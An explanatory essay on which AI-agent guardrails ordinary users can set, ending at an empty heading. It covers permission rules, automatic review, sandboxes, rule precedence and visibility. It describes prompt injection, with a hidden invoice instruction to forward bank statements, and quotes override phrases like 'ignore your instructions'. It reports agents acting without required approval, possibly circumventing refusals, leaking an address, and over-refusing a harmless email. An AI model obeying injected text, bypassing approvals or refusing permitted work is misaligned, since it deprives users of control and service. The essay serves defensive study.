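# What end users can reasonably be expected to configure in AI safety guardrails

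## What guardrails are and which parts users can set

An AI guardrail is any limit on what an AI system may say or do, other than those that come from its training. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from printing certain words and a setting that stops an assistant from spending money without permission. Companies now leave many of these limits to end users, the people who use a product for their own purposes and did not build it. Many are ordinary users, meaning people without a background in software or security.

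Some companies use the word more narrowly. Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for people who build agent applications, uses it for checks on a model's input and output text. These checks include lists of forbidden words, a filter against messages such as "ignore your instructions", and a safety level that the builder sets to relaxed, balanced or strict. The controls are in the builder's workspace, so customers who chat with the finished product can't change them.

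### An assistant with an inbox, a calendar and a bank card

Suppose a user, Nora, has an assistant with access to her email, calendar and bank card. She types, "Find the plumber's invoice, pay it, and put his next visit in my calendar."

Her assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe agents as large language models (the systems behind chatbots) combined with ordinary software that executes the model's calls. A tool is a defined operation the agent can call, here "search email", "send email", "create event" and "make payment". The model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as the payee and the amount, and the software then carries out the call. A product can place a limit between those two steps.

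A standing rule is a limit that someone sets in advance for a whole kind of action, usually "allow", "ask" or "never". Nora might allow the assistant to read email, never let it delete any, and have it ask before making payments. An "ask" rule leads to a runtime approval, in which she says yes or no to a single action just before the assistant takes it, such as paying a plumber €180. In automatic review, a second model checks the proposed payment and approves or rejects it in her place. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If the assistant runs on her laptop inside a sandbox that holds only a folder of invoices, it cannot open her tax returns, whatever she approves. Any setting she doesn't change stays at its default.

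These limits guard against two failures. Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task, as when the assistant pays the plumber and then cancels Nora's boiler insurance because the repair seemed to make it unnecessary. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. A fraudster could send Nora a false invoice containing an instruction in white type to forward her bank statements to an outside address. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as her request and may act on it. Michael and Roesner argue that permissions are harder to design for agents than for older software partly because agents mix instructions with data, behave unpredictably and can take an open-ended range of actions.

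Automatic review and sandboxes are easy to confuse because both let an agent work with fewer interruptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers both. From version 2.1.283, its interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in "auto mode", where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic warns that this mode does not guarantee safety. *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, the documentation for Mistral's programming agent, describes that agent's automatic review as "a classifier, not a sandbox". A call that the second model judges safe runs with all the access of the user's own account. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same distinction for Claude Code, where permissions determine when the agent asks and the sandbox determines what the programs it starts can access.

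### Who sets which limit

Four parties set limits on an assistant like Nora's. The model developer trains the model and sets the rules that apply in every product that uses it. OpenAI assigns a level of authority to each policy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Defaults can be changed, so a user can have the model mock them. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Much of this works through training, which is at the edge of what counts as a guardrail, but Nora still can't override the hard rules through any setting in her assistant.

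The product maker, often the same company, decides which tools exist, which settings appear and what the defaults are. Nora cannot set a €50 spending limit if the menu contains only "allow" and "ask". Sometimes the maker offers permissions only as a bundle. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users whose connection to Google apps fails to go back and select all the requested permissions. A maker can also impose one rule on everybody. In Michael and Roesner's example, a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines fails both travellers who book through a specialist agency and travellers who don't want those details sent to anyone. They propose user-level permissions instead.

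When an employer or school provides the product, an administrator can set limits on it. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, the owner of an organisation's account can let Claude search and summarise email but prevent it from sending any, and members cannot override that. If the owner's setting for a service differs from the limit on a member's role, Anthropic applies the stricter one. OpenAI lets administrators choose when ChatGPT asks before using an app, with options that can range from "always ask" to "never ask". If Nora's employer had provided her assistant, an administrator could have blocked its access to the bank card before she first opened the assistant.

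Nora herself connects her accounts, chooses among the available standing rules, answers approval prompts and writes her requests. The services she connects still enforce their own limits. Claude cannot open a file her account has no access to, and her bank can still decline a card payment.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four standing rules Nora could choose from: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. The last is not in the account-wide menu, though it may appear for a single app. When an action needs her approval, ChatGPT shows a card that names the app and the proposed action, with buttons to deny it, allow it once or, in some cases, always allow such actions. OpenAI decides what counts as low risk. It lists sending an email or invitation, deleting a file and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review, so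 even under "allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT could show a card for the payment to the plumber or refuse to make it. Changing any of these rules does not revoke the access Nora granted when she connected her Google account. To end that access, she has to disconnect the account.

The Claude chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It can now send Gmail messages as well as read them, and the Tom's Guide review *Claude can now send Gmail emails* advises readers to keep approval on for every message. However, when Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

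### Instructions and enforced limits

Nora can type "never send an email without checking with me", or she can set the "send email" tool to "ask". The typed sentence is an instruction, which reaches the model as text and works only if the model follows it. The setting is an enforced limit, which software outside the model applies to every call. If the fraudster's hidden line causes the model to ignore her instruction and call the tool, the software will still hold the email until she approves it.

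Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes between permission rules, which the program enforces, and instructions that a user writes in a request or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing notes to the model. The instructions affect what Claude tries to do but not what the program allows. When a user denies a tool by its bare name, the program removes it from the model's view. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares rules that rely on the model's own compliance to asking the agent to promise to behave.

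Automatic review falls between the two. A second model makes the decision and software enforces it, but hostile text may mislead that model too. An enforced rule can still be a poor one, because the software applies what the rule literally covers, which may be more or less than its writer meant.

### Ordinary users, developers and self-hosters

Software developers can use more of these controls than ordinary users can. An ordinary user gets menus and approval cards. A developer who uses Claude Code or Mistral's agent also gets configuration files, in which they can allow one command and forbid another by name. Developers need some of these extra controls because the default settings can be permissive. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a command can reach protected university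 data or authentication keys. It says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. Technical skill therefore does not guarantee that someone understands the controls. Research on developers has mostly studied how they write down what they expect of an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says this research offers limited insight into how developers interpret and answer permission requests.

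People who install and run an open-source agent themselves do part of the product maker's work and all of the administrator's. Someone who sets up OpenClaw, for example, can edit a settings file that lists allowed and forbidden tools for each agent, and can control network access through Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The settings file is the same for people who have the training for this work and for those who may have only followed an installation guide.

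Wang and colleagues describe a cliff between these groups because end users' rules depend on the model's compliance, while software enforces developers' rules. Their own data suggest a slightly smaller difference. They class Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI as rules written by end users, and software enforces both. Those are programmers' tools, but the "Blocked" setting in Claude's chatbot is also meant to hold whatever the model decides, and it takes one click. An ordinary user can therefore have an enforced limit, as long as the product offers the one they want.

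### What 21 products ask people to do

Wang and colleagues analysed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plug-ins, as of April 2026. They sorted every mechanism that involves a person, even implicitly, into five categories.

| Category | What it would mean for Nora | Papers | Systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Connect the inbox and leave the bank card out | 4 | 16 |
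| Runtime approval | Confirm the €180 payment | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Write a rule such as "never delete email" | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Mark email from strangers as untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing extra: the system checks each action against her request | 5 | 0 |

The empty row for trust labels is the hardest to explain. The effort of labelling does not fully explain it, because researchers have proposed versions that need little labelling and no company adopted those either. Wang and colleagues suspect, though they have not tested it, that people readily judge whether an action is risky but do not naturally think of a data source as having a level of trust.

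The sample leans heavily towards tools for programmers and businesses, and the information comes from public documents. It is therefore a better guide to what companies build for skilled users than to what Nora would find in a consumer app.

From this survey the authors argue that people must stay involved in an agent's security decisions, because only they know what they want. "Pay the plumber" leaves out whether Nora disputes the bill and how much she would spend without reviewing the payment, and no model can recover facts that nobody gave it. They cite an experiment on underspecified programming tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success by up to 74%. Requests can also authorise too much. A user who writes "read the file and follow its instructions" has authorised any instructions a stranger put in it. Having another model review the agent's actions gives limited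 protection, since an attacker who can mislead the agent may mislead the reviewer in the same way. An explicit rule from the user leaves less to guess. Software can immediately check whether a file is in a permitted folder, while a model has to infer whether opening it serves the task.

Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not make all this unnecessary, because missing context and the weakness shared by agent and reviewer do not depend on capability. Their argument is stronger for context than for the shared weakness, since an attacker has fewer ways to manipulate a reviewer that sees only the proposed payment and not the email behind it. They also accept that tightly constrained reviewers may suit narrow checks.

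The survey's appeal to industry practice is already out of date. It takes the absence of intent anchoring from all 21 systems as a sign that companies have learned not to rely on it. But two products have features that fit its description of intent anchoring, and one of these is now a starting mode. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, and Mistral's automatic review judges each call from the request and the call's details. Explicit "ask" rules in Claude Code and blocked commands in Mistral's agent take effect regardless of the reviewer, but someone has to write them first.

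The argument from intent is sound but limited. Nora knows better than any model whether she wants to pay the plumber, but that doesn't mean she can predict what "allow low-risk actions" will let through, or notice the wrong account number on an approval card. Wang and colleagues think current controls either wear people out with prompts or leave the agent too free, and they ran no user studies. Which of these choices can an ordinary user make well?

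## What it takes to write a correct guardrail

Suppose Nora tells her assistant, "Handle my email, but do not leak anything private." A friend looking after her inbox would mostly know what she meant, but before software can enforce the instruction, someone has to decide what it covers and write that down in a form the software applies correctly. This takes eight steps, and Nora can make a mistake at any of them.

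### Deciding what the rule covers

She starts by listing what the rule should protect, and first thinks of her bank statements and a recent blood test. The inbox also holds one-time login codes, a friend's account of her divorce and Nora's home address. Whether any of these is private depends on who receives it. Her doctor should see the blood test, and the plumber needs the address. Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. A list of secret documents would probably not have prevented that, because few people would think to include their address.

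Next she has to foresee how the harm could happen. A fraudster could hide instructions in an email. The assistant could pick the wrong person from her contacts, or a connected app could pass on what it receives. The company that runs the assistant also receives whatever the assistant reads. These dangers need different limits, because confirming the recipient's name catches a wrong contact but doesn't protect data on the company's servers. Even specialists skip this step. Six of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed have no threat model, meaning a statement of who or what could cause harm and how. Only one of the 21 treats the agent's provider as a possible adversary.

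Then she lists the actions that could let private information out. Sending an email is the obvious one. Others are replying to everyone on a thread, forwarding a message with older messages beneath it, sending a calendar invitation, sharing a link and creating a filter that copies incoming mail to another address. Programmers face the same problem. A Claude Code user can restrict the agent's web-fetching tool to approved sites, but Anthropic warns that an agent with access to the shell, where programmers type commands, can still reach any site through a download program such as curl. Someone who has never heard of curl wouldn't know about this second route.

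The fourth step is to define the rule's scope and exceptions. "Never send health information, except to my doctor" leaves open whether the receptionist counts as the doctor, and whether "I can't come on Friday, I'm at the hospital" counts as health information. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives a similar example in which a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. That payment is fine, but the user may later have an employee named Bob. *AgentSpec* therefore proposes a rule that makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. The rule is a few lines long, but it works only if someone also supplies the code that determines who is family.

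### Getting the software to apply it

Rules often overlap, so the writer has to know which one wins. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for Docker's own agent software, includes an example file that looks like this in shortened form:

```yaml
permissions:
  allow:
    - "read_*"
    - "shell:cmd=ls*"
  ask:
    - "shell:cmd=git push*"
  deny:
    - "shell:cmd=sudo*"
    - "shell:cmd=rm*-rf*"
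```

An asterisk stands for any text. The file lets the agent use every tool whose name starts with "read_" and list the files in a folder (ls). It makes the agent ask before uploading code to a shared server (git push). It blocks commands that use administrator rights (sudo) and commands that delete whole folders without confirmation (rm -rf).

The software checks the "deny" list first, then "allow", then "ask", and applies the first match. If nothing matches, the session's general safety mode applies. Suppose the writer tires of prompts and adds "shell" to the "allow" list, expecting the agent still to ask before uploading code. The agent won't ask, because the software finds the match under "allow" first. Choosing the "autonomous" safety mode would also remove that prompt, because that mode overrides "ask" entries in the file.

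Claude Code has the same three lists but reads them in the order deny, ask, allow, so its agent would still ask. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Which rule takes precedence can differ even within one product. In Claude Code, the University of Vermont explains, an administrator's "deny" permission rule is final, but in the sandbox settings, permission to read a file overrides a ban on reading it.

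In Claude Code, a narrow "allow" rule cannot make an exception to a broad "deny" rule. If Nora's email assistant worked the same way, a ban on sending health information would also block messages to her doctor, even if she added a rule allowing them. She would have to replace the ban with an "ask" rule and approve every medical email herself.

Nora also needs to know where the software enforces the rule. When a Claude Code user bans the agent from reading a file, the ban covers the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that the program recognises as reading files, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Docker says its permissions help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary against an agent the user doesn't trust. Nora's rule on the "send email" tool might not apply to calendar invitations, and it wouldn't apply to a second assistant connected to the same inbox.

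Testing a rule takes examples that it should catch and examples that it shouldn't. Codex lets the writer put both into the rule file and checks them when it loads the file. One of OpenAI's example rules makes the agent ask before it runs "gh pr view", which displays a proposed code change, but the rule doesn't match if the agent puts an option between "pr" and "view". Some mistakes produce no warning. Claude Code accepts "Grep(docs/**)" as a ban on searching the folder "docs", but the rule has no effect because the program checks searches against "Read" rules. Nora's tests would include the blood test sent to her doctor, the same result sent to a stranger, and her address sent to the plumber. Unless the product has a test command, she would have to try these with real messages.

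Finally, she has to revise the rule when the tools change. A user who gave Claude full permission for Gmail when it could only read messages would want to reconsider now that it can send them. In Claude Code, one rule can allow every tool from a connected service, including any that the service adds later. Updates can also change what an existing rule does. Until version 2.1.268, a general ban on Claude Code's web-fetching tool also stopped the agent from reading artifacts, the pages it publishes on claude.ai. Researchers have paid little attention to revision. Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's review clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

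### How many cases a few settings cover

A short menu can't express what Nora wants. Suppose her assistant has 10 email tools: three for reading, three for organising, three for sending and one for deleting. She has 3 kinds of correspondent (family, professionals and strangers), and her messages contain 4 kinds of data (health, money, other people's confidences and everything else). That makes 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 cases.

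If she could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for each of the 120 cases, she would have 3^120 possible policies, a number with 58 digits. If the product instead offers one setting each for reading, organising, sending and deleting, she has 3^4 = 81. The sending setting applies the same answer to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 cases, including sending her blood test to her doctor and sending it to a stranger. If she chooses "never", the assistant can't send the test to her doctor. If she chooses "allow", it can send the test to a stranger, and if she chooses "ask", she has to approve every message, including dinner invitations.

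The huge number overstates her problem, because she would want the same answer in most of the 120 cases. She needs a separate answer only for the few that matter. A product could let her set a separate sending rule for each kind of recipient, which would split the 36 cases into three groups of 12. She would then have three sending rules to understand, and the software would have to recognise who counts as a professional.

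She also can't list every case in advance. Agents meet new subtasks and changed circumstances as they work, so Wang, Li and Tian argue that no set of permissions written before the task can be a complete solution.

### Ways to state a policy

Michael and Roesner sort the 21 proposals by what the user has to provide. The counts below add up to 22 because one proposal, AC4A, accepts both ordinary sentences and fixed choices. The examples for Nora are illustrations.

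| What the user provides | Proposals | What Nora might enter | What she has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 5 | Only her request | A request from which the system can infer the limits |
| Natural language | 6 | "Send health information only to my doctor" | Wording with little room for interpretation |
| Fixed choices | 5 | Send email: "ask" | What each option includes |
| Security labels | 3 | Blood test: private; stranger's address: public | The sensitivity of each source and destination |
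| Structured rules | 2 | Block "send" if the recipient is not on a list | Tool names, conditions and which rule wins |
| A program | 1 | Code that inspects each outgoing message | Programming, including unusual cases |

Natural language takes the least training to write, but its effect is hard to check. In four of the six proposals that use it, an AI model translates the user's policy into the rules the system applies. Nora would have to read the translation to find out what she had set, but she may have chosen natural language because she can't read rules.

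When users pick from fixed choices, there is no translation to check. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried use fixed choices. But Nora can only choose among the product maker's categories.

Instead of listing permitted actions, a system that uses security labels lets public data go to a private destination but stops private data from going to a public one. If Nora labels the blood test and her doctor's address as private, and everyone else's address as public, the blood test can go only to her doctor, without an extra rule. But if her bank is also a private destination, the blood test could go there too, so she needs more than two labels. These systems often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools, so someone else does most of the labelling.

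With structured rules, the user combines conditions from a set the designers provide. In Progent, one of the two proposals of this kind, the user can also pick one of three responses when the agent breaks a rule. AgentSpec is the only proposal that lets users write a policy as a program. It can express nearly any limit Nora might want, but she would need to be a programmer to use it. Wang, Li and Tian object that research on formal policy languages assumes skills that even ordinary developers lack.

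### Rules written by a model

A model could write the rules for the user. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested this, but first they wrote rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the dangers. Their handwritten rules for a household robot stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, across ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. Their handwritten rules for a programming agent were less precise. They inspected the 333 programs that these rules flagged and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

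They then asked o1, an OpenAI model that was among the best available at the time, to write the rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the robot and the programming agent, they also gave it a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules stopped 95.56% of the dangerous robot tasks and 87.26% of the risky code. For self-driving cars, where the model received no example cases, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

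The paper also reports a "recall" of 70.96% for the robot rules. Wang, Li and Tian cite this as evidence that the model missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints, but the paper may have swapped the terms "recall" and "precision". Recall normally means the share of dangerous actions that the rules stop, which the paper gives as 95.56% and calls "precision". Precision normally means the share of stopped actions that really were dangerous. Calculating it requires safe tasks as well as dangerous ones, and the paper calculates the 70.96% only after adding safe tasks. If the terms were swapped, the rules missed few dangers, but about three in ten of the actions they stopped were harmless. The paper describes errors of both kinds, so it doesn't settle whether the terms were swapped.

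Those errors show what can go wrong when a model turns a sentence into a rule. Some of the rules were too narrow. The model protected only the sensitive system files in its examples, not similar ones. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When instructed to avoid pouring liquids where the result would be unsafe, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. A model could make similar mistakes with Nora's sentence by banning all outgoing email, or by blocking only messages that contain the words "blood test".

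Wang, Poskitt and Sun recommend stating the requirements more precisely, which gives much of the work back to the person who wanted help. Current models would probably write better rules than o1 did, but Nora would still have to tell them whether she trusts the receptionist.

### Errors by experienced users

People with technical training also write rules that permit more than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives, a rule that allows Python also lets the agent delete files or upload data by running a Python program.

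Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very permissive one. In the second, about half did.

Some of these users may have wanted that. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, which suggests that many programmers prefer to work without them. Settings files don't show what people thought they were allowing. Anthropic also published the figures in a post that argues for replacing manual approval with automatic review, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of users' rules. When automatic review is on, it now ignores "allow" rules this broad.

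Network administrators were writing similar rules for firewalls more than twenty years ago. A firewall uses these rules to decide which traffic may pass between networks. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 sets of rules that companies had used between 2003 and 2005, looking for 36 kinds of error. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines send any kind of traffic to any destination, and 42% let outside traffic reach Microsoft file-sharing and related services, a common route for computer worms at the time.

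Wool found that more complex firewall configurations had more types of error. He calculated complexity mainly from the number of rules, network connections and defined groups of machines. The number of error types was roughly 8 × log10(complexity) − 10, so a configuration ten times as complex had about eight more. He advised companies to install a separate small firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding more rules to the main one.

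Wool's sample probably exaggerates the problem. The companies had bought software to audit their firewalls, some of them apparently because they could no longer manage the rules. He also judged the rules by general good practice, without knowing what each company wanted. He may therefore have counted a risky rule as an error when the company had a reason for it, or missed an error because he didn't check for protection the company needed.

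In the second study, administrators with the latest version of the firewall software made about as many errors as those with older versions. Wool's earlier study of 37 sets of rules, published in 2004, had found slightly fewer errors in later versions of one manufacturer's product. He attributes that improvement to the manufacturer's safer defaults for general options, which accounted for eight of the twelve errors he counted. All 36 errors in the second study came from rules that administrators had to write themselves.

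## What users can see of the system's behaviour

The administrators in Wool's studies could at least read their own rules and buy software to check them. Nora has a settings page, a chat window and whatever the assistant reports about its work. People can set some limits well with almost no information about the assistant's behaviour. Nora doesn't need a log, for example, to decide that the assistant should never delete email. Other limits may be hard to set well without seeing what the assistant does, what it could do, and what the setting changed. How much this information matters therefore needs testing for particular limits and particular gaps in what she can see.

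### Three kinds of visibility

Users have visibility of actions if they can find out what the system has done or is doing, such as which emails it opened and whom it paid. They have visibility of reach if they can find out what it could do with its current access, including things it has never done. They have visibility of effect if they can find out what changed after they altered a setting.

A product can show any two of the following without the third: what the assistant has done, what it can do, and what a change in settings does. Suppose Nora's email assistant keeps a full log and has a test button that shows how each new setting would treat a sample message. She could still fail to realise that the assistant can create forwarding filters, because it has never created one and no page lists its tools. With the list but no log, she would know that the assistant can forward her mail but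 not whether it did so last night. With both, she could withdraw the assistant's access to a folder of tax returns and still not know whether a task from last week can open it, unless the product shows this.

Information shown on the screen can also be useless. Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that garbled Windows file paths on the card asking for access to a folder. Affected users could see that Claude was requesting access to a folder, but perhaps not which one.

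### Walkthroughs of five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex in May and June 2026. They used new accounts in a clean environment and looked through the menus for permission settings. Then they granted access to a Gmail account or a local folder, gave the agent a task, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the task under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the access, made the request again, and checked whether the menus showed the withdrawal.

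Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's console, a panel of technical messages that few ordinary users open, showed that the app had marked the action as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the console record doesn't depend on it. They concluded that a model sometimes decided whether approval was needed, without notifying the user. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" had no way of knowing that the setting allowed exceptions.

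Cowork did not make the effects of its permissions clear to users. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. This contradicted the wording of Cowork's permission request. The only remedies they found were using the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

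ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without the approval that ordinary chat required, and it had no permission settings for that browser. A user who expected the same rules in both modes would have been wrong. Ordinary chat also refused to send a harmless test email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", citing OpenAI's safety checks. The user could see that something had blocked the message but had no setting to inspect or change. Codex was clearer because its automatic review had a visible switch. The switch was off by default, but it covered every tool in the session at once.

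Michael and Roesner argue that frequent approval prompts can make users seem in control while their actual control shrinks. Their evidence covers five products from two companies, and they could not inspect the products' software. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found missing or deceptive options for revoking access, so the trouble with Cowork was probably not unusual.

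### The move to automatic review

Some of these findings are now out of date. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week, automatic review would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how each mode handles the permissions a user has chosen for a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail).

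| Mode | "Always allow" | "Needs approval" | "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude goes ahead | Claude asks the user | Claude cannot act |
| Auto | Claude goes ahead with reading, and decides for itself about writing and deleting | Claude decides for itself | Claude cannot act |
| Skip | Claude goes ahead | Claude goes ahead | Claude cannot act |

Only Manual mode guarantees that the user will be asked about an action marked "Needs approval", and it is no longer the default on most plans. In Auto mode, Claude can approve the action itself, and in Skip mode nobody reviews it. "Always allow" also varies by mode, because in Auto mode Claude may still stop an email that the user has allowed in advance. Only "Blocked" has the same effect in every mode. The table also matters to people who never chose Cowork, because Anthropic began merging it into ordinary conversations in September,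 according to the company's *Release notes* (2026).

The behaviour Michael and Roesner found in a console log therefore resembles one that Anthropic now documents, and a menu beside the message box shows which mode is on. Anthropic also points users to an option that makes Claude ask before every use of a particular connector tool. Michael and Roesner had found no way to do this and could only block the tool. Nora could now get what "Needs approval" seems to mean, but she would have to learn that the label's meaning depends on the mode and that a separate option exists.

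Nora might also miss the change of default. Anthropic announced it in an update to an August post about Claude Code, and the release notes up to 12 November have no entry for it. Users may have seen a notice in the app, which Anthropic had promised Claude Code users in August. Automatic review may well make better decisions than a tired person clicking "Allow", but Nora could still be unaware of what is making them.

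Anthropic does not explain how users can revoke Claude's access to a folder in Cowork, though it explains how to delete a task and states that Claude can reach only the folders a user has connected. Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers reach local files through the desktop app, so closing the app cuts off access until someone opens it again. Claude also has to ask before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic's browser extension has clearer controls. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a page that lists the websites a user has approved, keeps a history of permissions and lets the user revoke them.

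OpenAI's product appears to have changed as well. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, but the company's help page now lists standing rules that do this. Any walkthrough of these products and any user's knowledge of them will quickly go out of date.

### What professionals can see

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues studied people who use programming agents at work. They interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners with answer options based on the interviews. Almost half of the interviewees described a partial understanding of the agent's behaviour or none. In the survey, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial understanding and 0.9% none. The results may differ partly because the survey offered fixed answers and people tend to overrate their own understanding.

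To find out what an agent did, 73.9% of the practitioners surveyed review its changes by hand. Programmers often do this with a diff, which marks each line added to or removed from a file. The survey also found that 67.0% check logs or the reasoning trace (the commentary the agent displays as it works), and 39.1% use a second tool or agent. One interviewee described the limits of this approach: "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

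Interviewees were less sure how the agent chose its actions, when it would ask permission and how it used their data. One interviewee could not tell what the agent's sub-agents, the helpers it starts for parts of a task, were doing or what instructions they had. Another found each permission request easy to understand but lost track after letting the agent bypass the requests. A third said the reasoning disappeared when the final answer arrived. In the survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents really took the actions they reported. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, only 27.1% considered agents transparent without qualification.

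The study also describes a case where a user lacked visibility of effect. An interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, since agents commonly look for another way after a refusal. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals or got around them. Even if the log listed every command, the interviewee would still have had to work out whether those commands achieved what had just been forbidden.

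All of these participants are professionals. About 70% of the survey respondents had worked in IT for at least six years, and the researchers recruited them through industry contacts, social media and online communities for software developers and agent users. The study therefore doesn't measure what ordinary users can see. Nora can't use a diff or a list of shell commands the way these professionals can, but much of what her assistant produces is emails and appointments, which she can read as well as any programmer. That doesn't help her find out which files it opened or what it passed to a connected app.

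The survey also shows that people don't always need to watch what an agent does. 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees paid less attention there. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time. A good enforced limit can replace much of the need to see an agent's actions, but users still need to see what the agent can reach. If a sandbox holds only copies of old invoices, Nora can reasonably ignore what the assistant does inside it, but she has to know what the sandbox contains and which connections lead out of it.

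### Why failures are often silent

Users can't tell whether a rule is working from the fact that no blocks have been reported. Suppose Nora sets a rule that only her accountant may receive her bank statements, and the assistant reports no blocks for three months. There may have been no forbidden messages to block, in which case she would see no reports even if the rule were broken. The assistant may also have shared a statement with a stranger through a link that the rule doesn't cover, and she would see no report of that either.

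A small calculation shows how little she learns from this. Say she starts out 80% sure that the rule works. Each week there is a 1% chance that the assistant attempts something a working rule would block and report. If the rule works, the chance of 12 weeks without a block is 0.99^12, or about 0.89. If the rule is broken, the chance is 1, because a broken rule never blocks anything. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that the rule works:

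(0.8 × 0.89) / (0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.78

After three quiet months she should be very slightly less confident than when she started. If she could also search every outgoing message and shared link and found no leak, she would know that there had been no attempt, and her estimate would return to 80%. It would be far more useful to ask the assistant to send a harmless dummy statement to a second address of her own and see whether the rule stops it, though this would test only that one route.

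Rules that block too much are easier to notice than rules that allow too much. If a rule stops the assistant from sending Nora's blood test to her doctor, the surgery will ask for it and she will probably loosen the rule. She gets no similar complaint when a rule lets too much through. If she corrects only the mistakes she notices, her settings will tend to become more permissive over time. Automatic review can make even the blocks harder to see, because after a block Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task, and Nora may notice only the finished task.

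Some settings also have less effect than their place in a menu suggests. Anthropic tells organisations that a change to Cowork's network access applies only to sessions that start afterwards. The network limits don't cover Claude's web search, web fetching tool or connectors. An administrator who restricts the network to three approved sites could reasonably, but wrongly, believe that Claude can get information only from those sites.

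Users can misjudge what a setting does even if they test it or read the saved configuration. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an organisation can limit connectors through roles that it defines for its members, but Anthropic warns that an owner who tests these limits from their own account may not see what the members see. The broad "allow" rules that Claude Code ignores during automatic review stay in the settings file, so someone who reads the file during that time sees rules that are not in force. Anthropic explains that these rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic documents both behaviours, and neither is a malfunction.

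A count of blocks isn't enough to tell whether a limit works. Anthropic reports that automatic review has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business customer, since mid-May. The company presents this as evidence that the review is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the review intervenes, but not how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones went ahead. Anthropic's separate tests are better evidence on that point.

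### More display means more to read

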